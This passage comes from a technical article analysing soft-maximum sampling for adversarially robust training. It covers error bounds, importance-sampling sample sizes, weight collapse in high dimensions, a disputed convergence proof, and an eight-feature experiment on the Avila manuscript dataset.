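Suppose half of the perturbation set has loss 0 and the other half has loss 1. The soft maximum is 0.62 at τ = 1, 0.93 at τ = 0.1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.01. At low temperature it falls short of the true maximum by about τ log 2, the price of a bad region that fills only half of the set. In general, if a share q of the set has losses of at least t, the average of exp(L/τ) is at least q exp(t/τ), and so

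$$S_\tau\ \ge\ t-\tau\log(1/q).$$

The soft maximum depends only logarithmically on the probability q of a small bad region. For many losses, though, q shrinks exponentially with m, so log(1/q) grows in proportion to m.

### The two error bounds

Piat and colleagues bound the smoothing bias with the shrinking argument that also gave the N^(−1/m) rate for the largest-of-N estimate. With τ as the shrinking factor, for τ of at most 1, at least a share τ^m of the ball lies within τD of the worst perturbation, where D is the ball's diameter. If φ(r) is the most that the loss can change over a distance r, the inequality above gives

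$$0\ \le\ \max_u L-S_\tau\ \le\ m\tau\log(1/\tau)+\varphi(\tau D).$$

For a loss that changes by at most l per unit of distance, the second term is lτD.

The bound on the sampling error has no such geometry in it. Let Δ be the range of the loss, its highest value minus its lowest. One exponential has a standard deviation of at most exp(L_max/τ), so the mean of N of them typically misses by at most exp(L_max/τ)/√N. The logarithm turns this into a relative error, and neither the sampled mean nor the true one can be smaller than exp(L_min/τ). Dividing one by the other gives

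$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\hat S_{\tau,N}-S_\tau\big|\ \le\ \frac{\tau\,e^{\Delta/\tau}}{\sqrt N}.$$

The same smoothing works for the distributional form of the problem, where Azizian and colleagues proved an approximation result as the regularisation vanishes. Le (2025), in *Entropic smoothing and gradient approximation for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization*, bounds the bias for this form by Cτ|log τ| when τ is small. The constant C can depend on m, because the proof assumes only that a small ball of radius r receives a share of the draws of order r^m. Le also proves that the sampled version converges as N grows, but does not give a rate.

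### Why the temperature has to fall

The two bounds together explain how an estimate can have a dimension-free error and still need exponentially many draws:

1. At a fixed temperature, the bound on the sampling error contains N, τ and Δ, but not m.
2. The bound on the smoothing bias contains m as a factor.
3. To keep mτ log(1/τ) below a fixed accuracy a as m grows, τ must fall roughly as a/m (slightly faster, because of the logarithm).
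4. At τ = a/m the factor exp(Δ/τ) equals exp(Δm/a), and N must grow roughly as its square, exp(2Δm/a), to offset it.

The first step is correct, and Δ need not grow with m either. For the linear test loss, Δ is 2 in every dimension. Dimension matters only when the user wants the true maximum instead of the soft one.

The same trade-off determines how fast the total error can fall with N. If τ = 1/(κ log N), the factor exp(Δ/τ) becomes N^(κΔ), which grows more slowly than √N when κ is below 1/(2Δ). The sampling error then vanishes and the bias dominates. Piat and colleagues give the resulting rate as 1/log N. Their bias formula has an extra factor of log(1/τ), which makes the rate log log N/log N, but the difference matters little here. Halving an error of order 1/log N requires doubling log N, and therefore squaring N, so a user who has drawn a thousand perturbations needs a million to halve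 the error and 10¹² to halve it again.

This schedule requires the user to know Δ for every model that training might visit. Piat and colleagues offer τ = c/log log N, which does not require Δ but has an even slower rate. With c = 1, 500,000 draws give τ = 0.39, and 10^100 draws would lower it only to 0.18.

The bounds above are upper bounds, and they are very loose. Suppose we allow a total error of half the maximum for the linear test loss with m = 8, with 0.4 for the bias and 0.1 for the sampling. The first bound then requires τ = 0.0104, and the second requires about 10^165 draws, yet one random draw in 163 already has a loss above half the maximum. Bounds this loose cannot establish that the growth is real, but the test loss is simple enough that we can calculate the soft maximum directly.

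### The soft maximum of the linear test loss

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the coordinates are independent. With k = 1/(mτ),

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{L/\tau}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\,e^{k u_j}=\left(\frac{\sinh k}{k}\right)^{m},\qquad S_\tau=m\tau\log\frac{\sinh k}{k}.$$

The dimension m and the temperature τ appear only through their product mτ, so τ has to fall exactly as 1/m to keep the soft maximum at the same value. When mτ is small, the bias is close to mτ log(2/(mτ)), so the factor m in the bound of Piat and colleagues is necessary.

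If τ stays at 0.1, the soft maximum is 0.20 for m = 8 and 0.0021 for m = 784, while the true maximum is 1 in both cases. For m = 784, five draws are enough to bring the typical error below 0.01, although the general bound requires 2.4 × 10¹⁹. However, the soft maximum is then hardly different from the average loss.

Now let τ fall until the soft maximum reaches half of the true one. This requires log(sinh k/k) = k/2, whose solution is k = 4.307, where both sides equal 2.154. The temperature is therefore 0.232/m. The Gibbs distribution tilts each coordinate separately towards 1, with a density proportional to exp(k u_j), and the mean of each coordinate is coth k − 1/k = 0.768. Its relative entropy from the uniform distribution is

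$$\mathrm{KL}(G\|U)=m\Big[k\,(0.768)-\log\frac{\sinh k}{k}\Big]=m\,(3.309-2.154)=1.155\,m\ \text{nats}.$$

The penalised average gives the same height. The average loss under G is 0.768 and the penalty is τ × 1.155m = 0.268, so the difference is 0.5.

### How many draws the average of exponentials needs

Estimating this average is a case of importance sampling, in which draws from one distribution receive weights so that they represent another. Here the draws are uniform and the target is G. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of draws required is close to

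$$N\approx\exp\big(\mathrm{KL}(G\|U)\big).$$

A point drawn from G is ρ times as likely under G as under uniform sampling, and the mean of log ρ under G is KL(G‖U). If log ρ varies little around this mean, G puts most of its mass on a region that fills about exp(−KL) of the set. Uniform sampling takes about exp(KL) draws to hit this region, and until then the sample misses the points that contribute most of the average being estimated.

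Let s be the standard deviation of log ρ under G. The theorem shows that if log N exceeds KL by many times s, the estimated average is close to the true one, and if log N falls short of KL by many times s, the estimate is very likely too low. A variance bound could not establish the second result, because the variance can be large even when the estimate is nearly always accurate.

For the test loss, s is about √m. The table lists the temperature at which the soft maximum is 0.5, the number of draws given by Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula, and the typical estimate from 500,000 draws at that temperature.

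| m | Temperature τ | KL(G‖U) in nats | Draws needed | Estimate from 500,000 draws (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.029 | 9.2 | 10^4 | 0.50 |
| 784 | 0.00030 | 906 | 10^393 | 0.091 to 0.095 |
| 3,072 | 0.000076 | 3,549 | 10^1,541 | 0.047 to 0.048 |
| 150,528 | 0.0000015 | 173,889 | 10^75,519 | 0.0068 to 0.0069 |

These exponents are somewhat uncertain. For m = 784, one standard deviation of log ρ is 27.8 nats, which changes the number of draws by a factor of 10^12. When the number of draws is well below 10^393, the lower half of the theorem shows that the estimated average is probably far too low. With 10^272 draws, the chance that it reaches even half its true value is at most 8%.

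Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, have since found the exact condition. The ratio of the estimated to the true average tends to 1 if and only if ρ(Y)/N tends to zero, where Y is a random point drawn from the target, so N has to grow faster than the density ratio at typical points of G. For the test loss, the required N therefore does grow exponentially in m, and slightly faster than the simple rule's exp(1.155m), because log N must exceed 1.155m by more than the order of √m.

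An older rule uses the variance of the weights. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, bound the error by a multiple of √(R/N), where R is the average of ρ² under uniform sampling. For the test loss, R = (k coth k)^m, or 4.31^m, which gives 119,000 draws for m = 8 and 10^497 for m = 784. That many draws suffice, but for m = 784 the entropy rule puts the threshold at 10^393. Chatterjee and Diaconis found that the variance rule also overestimates the sample size for binomial distributions, and *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) argues that the variance can be arbitrarily less accurate than the entropy for choosing a sample size.

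### One draw with nearly all the weight

Below the threshold the sample fails in a characteristic way. Draw k contributes to the estimate in proportion to its weight

$$w_k=\frac{\exp(L_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(L_j/\tau)}.$$

At m = 784, the sampled losses have a standard deviation of 0.0206. Dividing the losses by the temperature from the table, τ = 0.00030, raises this to about 70. Among N = 500,000 normally distributed values, the largest exceeds the second largest by an average of about 1/√(2 log N), or 0.2 standard deviations. This gap is about 13.6 in the exponent, so the largest loss gets roughly 800,000 times the weight of the second largest.

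Statisticians call this weight collapse and first studied it in particle filters. A particle filter tracks a changing system, such as the weather, with many simulated states, and weights each state by how well it fits the latest observations. When many quantities are observed, the log-weight is a sum of many terms, as it is for the test loss. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, simulated Gaussian systems with 10, 50 and 100 dimensions, using d^2.5 draws in d dimensions, from 316 to 100,000. Over 400 repetitions at each setting, the largest weight still moved towards 1 as the dimension rose. Heavy-tailed noise slowed the collapse but did not prevent it, even with 3.2 million draws in 400 dimensions.

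The proofs agree with the simulations. As *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) summarises the argument, the spread of the log-weights grows as the square root of the dimension while the gap between the top two draws shrinks only as 1/√(2 log N), so the largest weight tends to 1 unless N grows exponentially. According to Bengtsson and colleagues, resampling at intervals, the standard remedy for filters that run over time, does not remove this obstacle in large systems. *How to avoid the curse of dimensionality* (2017) also reports that the number of simulated states needed to delay collapse by a fixed time increases exponentially.

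A convenient measure of collapse is the effective sample size,

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2},$$

which equals N when all weights are the same and 1 when one draw has all the weight. When N is large enough for the estimate to work, N_eff is roughly N/R. For m = 8 and 500,000 draws this is only about 4, yet the soft maximum is accurate to about 0.01, because the small τ in front of the logarithm shrinks the relative error. A low effective sample size is therefore not fatal by itself. What matters is whether the draws reach the region where G has its mass.

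The usual standard error does not reveal the failure, because the sample contains none of the draws that would make the sampled variance large. For the soft maximum, the standard error is τ√(1/N_eff − 1/N), which never exceeds τ. In the example with m = 784, a user would report an estimate of about 0.09 with a standard error of 0.0003, while the true soft maximum is 0.5.

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved a general version of this warning for ordinary importance sampling. For any tolerance, there is a number of draws at which the estimated variance is probably below the tolerance, whatever the problem, even though some problems need far more draws. Their bound on this number is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem has little direct practical use. Their numerical example is more persuasive. They used draws from one binomial distribution to estimate an average under another, where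 the true value was 1. Up to a million draws, the reported standard deviation stayed fairly small and was a misleading guide to the actual error.

They propose watching the largest weight instead, averaged over repeated samples, and accepting the estimate only if this average is below a threshold such as 0.01. For a broad class of Gibbs distributions, they prove that the average becomes exponentially small once N passes the required number, and not before. They also give a counterexample in which half of the target's mass sits on one of a great many points. Until a draw hits that point, all weights are equal and the diagnostic shows no problem. The same happens with a loss that is flat except for one narrow spike. A large weight is therefore a reliable warning, but small weights do not guarantee that the draws have found the worst perturbations.

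### Within τ log N of the largest loss

One might hope that a better choice of temperature would save the method. A short inequality limits what any choice can achieve. With L̂_N again the largest sampled loss, the sum of the exponentials is at least its largest term and at most N times that term:

$$e^{\hat L_N/\tau}\ \le\ \sum_{k=1}^N e^{L_k/\tau}\ \le\ N e^{\hat L_N/\tau}.$$

Divide by N, take logarithms and multiply by τ:

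$$\hat L_N-\tau\log N\ \le\ \hat S_{\tau,N}\ \le\ \hat L_N.$$

The position within this interval depends only on the largest weight Q, because the sum equals exp(L̂_N/τ)/Q:

$$\hat S_{\tau,N}=\hat L_N-\tau\log N-\tau\log Q,\qquad \tfrac1N\le Q\le 1.$$

With equal weights, Q is 1/N and the estimate equals the largest sampled loss. With complete collapse, Q is 1 and the estimate is the largest sampled loss minus τ log N. These two cases bound the estimate and give the intervals in the last column of the table. For m = 784, τ log N is 0.0039, so the estimate is at most 0.0039 below the largest sampled loss.

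By the upper half of the inequality, the soft maximum estimate cannot exceed the largest sampled loss at any temperature, so every limit on the largest-of-N estimate also applies to it. For MNIST-sized inputs, reaching half the maximum of the test loss takes at least 10^139 draws on average, whatever the value of τ. This is far below the 10^393 draws needed to estimate the average of exponentials accurately at one particular temperature, because the estimate can come fairly close to the true soft maximum without that accuracy. With roughly 10^200 draws, the largest loss would be about 0.585 and τ log N about 0.135, so the estimate would be near 0.45 instead of 0.5. Taking the logarithm reduces the number of draws needed, but that number is still exponential in m.

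The lower half of the inequality matters for training. Under collapse, the estimate differs from the largest sampled loss by τ log N, and this constant is the same for every model. Minimising the estimate then ranks models almost exactly as the largest-of-N estimate would, and has the same tendency to favour models with narrow bad regions. (How the gradients behave is a separate matter, because the model changes during training.)

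Raising the temperature avoids collapse but lowers the target. With m = 784, 500,000 draws are at least exp(KL) only while τ is above about 0.004. At that temperature, the soft maximum is 0.053, while the largest sampled loss is 0.095 and the true maximum is 1. For an ImageNet-sized input, the highest soft maximum that 500,000 draws can estimate reliably is 0.0038. For an eight-dimensional input, it is 0.62, which would be a useful training target.

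### Losses that escape the exponential growth

The dimension m does not appear in Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, and it matters only if it increases the relative entropy between the Gibbs distribution and the uniform one. Beh and colleagues prove that if this entropy stays bounded, the number of draws only has to grow without limit, however fast the dimension grows.

For a linear loss with weight a_j on coordinate j, again over the cube, the coordinates remain independent under G, so the relative entropy is the sum of one term per coordinate. A coordinate adds about (a_j/τ)²/6 when a_j is much smaller than τ, and about log(2a_j/τ) − 1 when a_j is much larger. If only three coordinates matter and their weights are equal, the relative entropy at half the maximum is 3 × 1.155 nats, and the rule gives about 32 draws whether the input is a table with eight columns or a photograph with 150,528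 values.

The unimportant coordinates need not have zero weight. If each weight is half the one before (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on), then at half the maximum the sum over all the infinitely many coordinates is 3.6 nats, or about 36 draws. Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008), in *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, proved the corresponding result for Gaussian particle filters. They define an effective dimension as the sum of the variances of the draws along the directions that affect the weights. The weights do not collapse if this sum stays finite as the number of directions grows, but if it diverges, they collapse unless N grows fast enough. The sum can diverge slowly, growing only as the logarithm of the dimension when the variances fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

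A loss can depend on every coordinate and still be easy to estimate. One example is the largest coordinate of u for image-sized inputs. When t is half the maximum loss, the share q in the inequality S_τ ≥ t − τ log(1/q) is close to 1, so the temperature τ doesn't need to fall as m grows.

For a linear loss, the shape of the perturbation set can cancel the advantage. In a cube, each coordinate covers its full range regardless of the others, so a linear loss that depends on a single pixel is easy to maximise by sampling. In a uniform draw from a Euclidean ball, the radius limits the combined size of all m coordinates, so each is typically only about 1/√m of the radius. The single-pixel loss is then exactly as hard to maximise as a linear loss that depends on all pixels equally, because the ball is the same in every direction. For m = 784, the earlier limit of about one draw in 10^49 reaching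 half the maximum therefore applies to both losses at any temperature.

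## From accurate loss values to training that converges

Training uses the gradient of the robust objective to move the parameters θ downhill, and an accurate value doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient. For example, adding 0.001 sin(1000θ) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by as much as 1. The value bounds for the soft maximum therefore don't show whether training on it leads to a robust model, and Piat and colleagues analyse the gradients separately.

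### The gradient of the sampled soft maximum

Differentiating the sampled soft maximum gives a weighted average of the gradients at the N draws:

$$\nabla_\theta \hat S_{\tau,N}=\sum_{k=1}^{N} w_k\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,z+u_k).$$

The weights w_k are the same ones used to measure collapse. At a high temperature they are nearly equal, so the step is nearly the same as in ordinary training on random noise. Under collapse, one draw has nearly all the weight, so the step uses almost only the gradient at the worst sampled perturbation. This is effectively the worst-of-N method that worked for rotations and translations.

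Gradients need more draws than values do. If no gradient of the loss is longer than B, Piat and colleagues bound the expected sampling error of the gradient by

$$\frac{2B\,e^{\Delta/\tau}}{\sqrt N}.$$

This bound lacks the factor τ that made the corresponding bound for the value small at low temperatures. For the linear test loss with m = 8, an effective sample size of about 4 was enough to estimate the value of the soft maximum. With four effective draws, however, a sampled gradient is typically off by about half the spread of the gradients among the worst perturbations.

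The sampled gradient is also biased, because it is a ratio of two random sums. Each sum is right on average, but their ratio is not. The extreme case is N = 1, where the single weight is 1 at every temperature. The expected gradient is then that of the average loss, so one draw per step trains for average noise however small τ is. For large N the bias shrinks as 1/N. Write g(u) for the gradient at u, ḡ for its average under the Gibbs distribution G, and ρ for the density of G relative to uniform sampling. A second-order expansion gives

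$$\mathbb{E}\,\nabla_\theta\hat S_{\tau,N}-\nabla_\theta S_\tau\ \approx\ -\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_U\big[\rho^2\,(g-\bar g)\big].$$

The minus sign means that the sampled gradient is biased away from the perturbations that matter most to the soft maximum. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of training steps when each step uses fresh draws, but this bias remains. Multilevel estimators, which combine samples of several sizes, can reduce it, and *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024) cites work on them.

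### Slopes at a kink

As θ changes, a different perturbation can become the worst one, and the slope of the true robust objective can jump at the switch. The slope of |θ| jumps this way at zero, from −1 to 1. The Clarke subdifferential replaces the missing gradient at such a point with a set, which contains every limit of gradients at nearby smooth points and every weighted average of those limits. For |θ| at zero, the set is the whole interval from −1 to 1. A point is critical if its set contains zero. Minima are critical, but so are saddle points and maxima, such as the peak of −|θ| at zero.

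If the loss is smooth in θ, the subdifferential of the maximum consists of all averages of ∇L(θ, z + u) over perturbations u that attain the maximum. If only one perturbation attains it, the subdifferential is just the gradient at that perturbation. This justifies adversarial training in principle. Piat and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent reaches critical points if it uses an exact worst perturbation at every step, but PGD cannot guarantee finding one.

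### A fixed temperature and a fixed sample

*Regularized Robust Optimization with Application to Robust Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Piat and colleagues, already promised a "provably convergent algorithm". The current version has two sampling algorithms. The simpler one fixes τ and N and draws the perturbations u₁, …, u_N once, before training begins. Each training step then goes as follows:

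1. Pick a random batch of training examples.
2. Add all N perturbations to each example and compute the losses.
3. Turn the losses into weights, and average the N gradients with those weights.
4. Average the results over the batch and take a step downhill.

Because the draws never change, the sampled objective is a fixed, smooth function of θ, and step 3 computes each example's contribution to the gradient exactly. If the parameters stay bounded and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, training almost surely approaches critical points of this sampled objective.

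But a user wants critical points of the true objective. Piat and colleagues claim that, with probability at least 1 − 4/N^t, every critical point of the sampled objective in a bounded region is nearly critical for the true one, meaning that the true subdifferential at that point contains a vector close to zero. Their bound on this vector's length has a sampling part that grows with exp(Δ/τ) and √p, and a smoothing part that should vanish as τ falls. The factor √p appears because the draws are reused.

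### A falling temperature and a growing sample

The other algorithm is designed to find exact critical points. At step k, it draws a new set of N_k perturbations and uses a temperature τ_k that falls as training proceeds. After each step, it projects the parameters back onto a bounded convex region that the user chose in advance.

The region has to be set first. Otherwise, the user would need Δ to choose the temperature, but Δ would depend on where training goes, which the temperature influences.

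The theorem requires the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum while the step sizes themselves add up to infinity, as 1/k does. The crucial condition is

$$\tau_k\to 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{\Delta/\tau_k}}{\sqrt{N_k}}\to 0.$$

It makes both the smoothing error and the sampling error disappear. The loss must also have a continuous gradient in θ, which excludes ReLU networks but allows smoother activations such as ELU. A further technical condition rules out functions that oscillate infinitely often. Piat and colleagues conclude that, under these assumptions, the parameters almost surely approach the critical points of the true robust objective within the region, and that the objective value converges.

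The theorem guarantees convergence only in the limit of infinitely many steps. It doesn't guarantee a global minimum, and it doesn't give the distance from a critical point after any finite number of steps. The first limitation is common in neural network training, even without perturbations. The lack of a finite-time rate matters more here because the number of draws per step has to keep growing.

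Suppose Δ = 5, a modest range for a classification loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a loss of 5 means the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.7%. With N = 500,000, the ratio exp(Δ/τ)/√N is below 1 only when τ is above about 0.76. When the ratio is above 1, the bound on the gradient error is uninformative, because two averages of vectors of length at most B can never differ by more than 2B.

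The table shows how quickly the required N rises as τ falls. Its last column gives the soft maximum of a loss that equals 5 on a thousandth of the perturbation set and 0 elsewhere.

| Temperature τ | N at which exp(5/τ)/√N = 1 | Soft maximum (true maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,026 | 0.14 |
| 0.76 | 518,000 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 1.57 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3.27 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 4.31 |

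At the lowest temperature that the bound allows for 500,000 draws, the soft maximum is less than a tenth of the true maximum. The schedule τ = 1/log log N, which doesn't require Δ, meets the condition in the limit, but at N = 500,000 the ratio is about 550. The ratio stays below 1 only once N exceeds about 3 × 10¹⁵.

The proof needs these numbers, but far smaller ones may be enough for a particular loss. In the example from the table, 100,000 draws would include about a hundred from the bad region, which is plenty for a good gradient at any low temperature. Although m does not appear in the condition, the number of draws needed still grows exponentially for losses whose bad regions shrink with the dimension.

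A small training problem shows what this does to the trained model. Give the linear test loss a single parameter θ:

$$L(\theta,u)=\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2+\theta\cdot\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m u_j.$$

Without perturbations, the best parameter is θ = 2. The true robust objective is ½(θ − 2)² + |θ|, whose only critical point is θ = 1 in every dimension m. For positive θ, the perturbation should add 1 to the gradient. The sampled gradient instead adds a weighted average of the sampled means, which cannot exceed the largest sampled mean at any temperature. With 500,000 draws, that largest mean is typically 0.82 for m = 8, so training settles at θ = 1.18 or above. The corresponding lower limits are 1.905 for m = 784, 1.952 for m = 3,072 and 1.993 for m = 150,528. On photograph-sized inputs, training therefore converges without difficulty to almost exactly the non-robust solution.

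### Le's objection

Le objects to a step in the convergence proof. The current version of Le's paper attributes a gradient bound that is uniform in the parameters to Piat and colleagues' 2026 article in *Optimization*. Le writes that such a bound "cannot hold in general for a nonsmooth limiting objective" and that the proof establishes only pointwise convergence.

The disputed lemma concerns the exact soft maximum, before any sampling. According to the lemma, the largest distance between the smoothed gradient and the true subdifferential over all θ in a bounded region goes to zero as τ falls. The proof, however, fixes θ and shows that as τ falls, the Gibbs distribution concentrates on the worst perturbations, so the smoothed gradient approaches the true subdifferential. This argument is valid for each θ separately, but the temperature needed for a given accuracy can vary with θ, and near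 a kink it can be arbitrarily close to zero.

The loss L(θ, u) = θu, with u between −1 and 1, is enough to show this. The true objective is |θ|, with slope 1 for every positive θ. The soft maximum and its slope are

$$S_\tau(\theta)=\tau\log\frac{\sinh(\theta/\tau)}{\theta/\tau},\qquad S_\tau'(\theta)=\coth\frac{\theta}{\tau}-\frac{\tau}{\theta}.$$

Near zero, the smoothed slope is about θ/(3τ). At θ = τ/100 it is about 0.003, while the true slope is 1, so the gap is about 0.997. Lowering the temperature τ moves this point closer to zero but doesn't reduce the gap. At any fixed positive θ, the gap shrinks to zero as τ falls, roughly as τ/θ, but its supremum over all positive θ is 1 at every temperature.

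The same thing happens at any kink where the slope jumps. The smoothed gradient changes continuously with θ, so it passes through the values between the two slopes, while the true gradient on either side of the kink stays away from them. Robust training can produce such kinks wherever two perturbations tie for the highest loss.

Sampling makes the example worse for the fixed-temperature algorithm. The N draws almost never average exactly zero, so the minimum of the sampled objective lies slightly to one side of zero, typically at a distance of about √3 τ/√N. For τ = 0.01 and N = 500,000, this is 0.000024. The true slope there is 1 or −1, so the distance from zero to the true subdifferential is 1, however large N is and however small τ is. This contradicts the claim that critical points of the sampled objective are nearly critical for the true one. Yet training has succeeded, because it has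 found the true minimum to within 0.000024. The claim fails because it compares slopes at exactly the same θ.

The paper by Piat and colleagues doesn't discuss this objection, though it comes close in a remark that the lemma ensures convergence only along subsequences, with limits that are Clarke subgradients, and that this suffices for its algorithms. The remark describes the pointwise result correctly, but the theorems still state their bounds as uniform.

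### Comparing graphs instead of slopes

Le's replacement allows a small move in θ as well as a small error in the slope. The graph of the subdifferential consists of all pairs of a parameter and a slope available there. For |θ|, it has two horizontal pieces, at heights −1 and 1, joined at zero by a vertical segment. The smoothed slope rises steeply through the same region, and at a low temperature its curve stays close to the vertical segment. In this example, every point of the curve is within √τ of the graph. If |θ| is at most √τ, θ can be moved to zero, where every slope between −1 and 1 is available. If |θ| is larger, the slope error is at most τ/|θ|, which is below √τ.

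Le proves this kind of convergence in general. For every tolerance a and every bounded region, there is a temperature below which the smoothed gradient at any θ in the region lies within a of a true subgradient at some parameter within a of θ. People usually train at a fixed temperature, so if that temperature is small enough, critical points of the smoothed objective lie close to true critical points. With enough draws, the same holds for the sampled objective.

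The main step in the proof follows parameters that move while the temperature falls. If θ_k approaches θ and τ_k approaches zero, the Gibbs distributions at θ_k can only settle on perturbations that are worst at θ. For the share of Gibbs mass on perturbations with a loss within 2a of the maximum, Le has the lower bound

$$1-\frac{e^{-a/\tau}}{q_a},$$

where q_a is the smallest share, over all θ in the region, of random draws with a loss within a of the maximum. The dimension m isn't written in this bound, but q_a can shrink exponentially with it. The bound says nothing until τ is below a/log(1/q_a), and for the linear test loss that temperature falls as 1/m. With m = 784 and a = 0.25, it is about 0.0003.

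In the quantitative results, the dimension is easier to see. For losses that are smooth around their maximum, the constant C in Le's bound of Cτ|log τ| on the smoothing bias contains a term m/2, plus a logarithm of other constants, which may also grow with m. If the loss is weakly convex in θ, meaning that it becomes convex after adding κ‖θ‖²/2 for some κ, Le also bounds the distance between the two graphs by

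$$\sqrt{\frac{2C\tau|\log\tau|}{\kappa}}.$$

The distance is measured with slopes divided by 2κ. Slopes converge more slowly than values because halving this bound requires reducing the temperature to somewhat less than a quarter of its current level.

Le works mainly with the distributional form of robust training, which has an extra multiplier γ on the cost of moving probability. The theorems require γ to stay above a positive minimum. Le gives conditions that would justify this restriction but concedes that they may be incompatible with the theorems' assumptions. The pointwise objective has no multiplier, so it avoids this problem, and Le's underlying theorem about maxima applies to it directly.

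### Which convergence claims survive

The objection affects only the step from the smoothed gradient to the true subdifferential. It does not affect any of the results that compare the sampled soft maximum with the exact one at a fixed temperature, including the uniform bound on the gradient's sampling error.

| Claim | After the objection |
|---|---|
| The sampled value approaches the true maximum as N grows and τ falls at a suitable rate | Stands |
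| The smoothed gradient approaches the true subdifferential as τ falls | Holds at each fixed θ, but not uniformly |
| With τ and N fixed, training approaches critical points of the sampled objective | Stands |
| Those points are nearly critical for the true objective | False in general; they do lie near true critical points when τ is small enough and N large enough |
| With τ falling and N growing, training approaches true critical points | The published proof fails, but the conclusion can be recovered |

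The last claim still holds because its proof can use a weaker result than the uniform bound. Piat and colleagues use that bound to show that when θ_k approaches some limit, the expected gradients approach the subdifferential at that limit. Their sampling bound already shows that the expected sampled gradient approaches the smoothed one, since exp(Δ/τ_k)/√N_k tends to zero. Le's result on moving parameters then shows that the smoothed gradient approaches the subdifferential at the limit. Replacing the uniform bound with these two steps appears to repair the proof without new assumptions.

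Le also proves a rate in the number of training steps, which the earlier theorem lacked. The step size falls as 1/√k and the temperature as 1/k, while N_k is large enough to keep the expected error of the sampled value below a tolerance b throughout the region. If the loss is convex in θ, the expected gap to the global minimum after K steps is of order

$$\frac{\log K}{\sqrt K}+b.$$

This covers linear classifiers with the logistic loss, for example. For weakly convex losses, the same rate applies to the squared gradient of the Moreau envelope, a smoothed copy of the objective. This quantity measures how close training has come to a critical point.

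This rate is measured in steps rather than draws. Le proves that a suitable N_k exists but gives no practical rule for computing it, and describes the sample sizes as theoretical. As the temperature falls, the soft maximum approaches the true maximum, so keeping the error below b eventually requires draws whose loss is within about b of the worst case. For the linear test loss with m = 784, even a tolerance of one half requires at least roughly 10^139 draws per example in the later steps.

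## The experiment on eight input features and its cost on images

Piat and colleagues tested their method on a problem with eight inputs, where half a million random draws come fairly close to the worst perturbation. They used the Avila dataset, which records page layouts from a giant twelfth-century Latin Bible. The task is to use such measurements to identify which of twelve copyists produced a page.

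The dataset suited the experiment because eight inputs keep the sampling manageable and the very uneven classes bring out the conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy. Copyist A accounts for 41% of the examples, and copyist B for only five examples.

The abstracts of their 2026 article in *Optimization* and of the earlier version, *Regularized Robust Optimization with Application to Robust Learning*, both mention experiments on "simulated and benchmark datasets". The current version reports results only for Avila.

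### Three ways to train a small network

The classifier has two hidden layers of 200 units each and 44,000 weights. Piat and colleagues trained it in three ways:

- ordinary training, with no perturbations;
- PGD adversarial training, with 40 uphill steps per attack;
- their own algorithm with a fixed temperature τ and a fixed set of N random perturbations.

Each run made 1,500 passes (epochs) through the 10,430 training examples, in batches of 100. The step size started at 0.01 and fell by a factor of ten every 300 epochs. The perturbation radius ε went up to 0.3 in the maximum norm. If the inputs were normalised to unit variance, as is usual, an adversary at the largest radius could move every measurement by 0.3 standard deviations.

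They then scored each network on 10,437 test examples. Test accuracy is the share of unperturbed examples that the network classifies correctly, and adversarial accuracy is the same share after a PGD attack. The third measure, which they call worst-case robustness accuracy, uses random draws. For T test examples x_i with labels y_i and a network that predicts F(x), it is

$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ \min_{k\le N}\ \mathbf 1\big[F(x_i+u_k)=y_i\big].$$

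An example counts as correct only if the network classifies all N perturbed copies correctly. This is the largest-of-N estimate again, with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

### Results close to PGD training

Ordinary training did poorly under attack. The two robust methods gave similar results throughout, and both lost accuracy on unperturbed examples as ε grew. Sampling did better than PGD training on unperturbed examples at moderate radii, while PGD training did slightly better under PGD attack. Piat and colleagues plot medians and quantiles over many random initialisations but give no table of accuracies. The spread between runs was small.

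The paper concludes that sampling performs similarly to adversarial training or slightly better. That is a little generous, because sampling was slightly better on unperturbed data but slightly worse under attack, which is what robust training is for. Still, sampling uses no input gradients and came close to a method that takes 40 gradient steps, which is a real success on eight inputs.

The dataset may have made the two methods' results more similar. At ε = 0.3, both kinds of robust network misclassified many examples from classes C through H as A. Those six classes make up about 43% of the data. Piat and colleagues explain that some feature vectors from these classes lie within ε of examples from class A. When two examples with different labels are that close, no classifier can be right over the whole perturbation set of both, so any successful robust method has to sacrifice accuracy on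 one of them, usually the one from the rarer class. A classifier that always predicted A would score about 41% under any attack, so 41% is the sensible baseline for the results at large radii.

The paper reports two settings inconsistently. The number of draws N is 500,000 in the main text but 150,000 in the appendix's table of settings, and the number of runs per configuration is 100 in the text but 50 in the plot captions. The difference in runs hardly matters because the runs vary so little. The difference in draws greatly changes the amount of computation but has little effect on the quality of the search. On the linear test loss with m = 8, the largest loss among 150,000 draws is typically 79% of the true maximum, compared with 82% for 500,000.

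### A temperature far below the theory

Piat and colleagues chose a temperature of τ = 0.0001 after training networks with a range of values for τ and N at a radius of 0.05. They estimated each network's worst-case test loss from a million random perturbations, more than were used to train any of the networks. The loss fell as τ shrank and N grew, as they expected.

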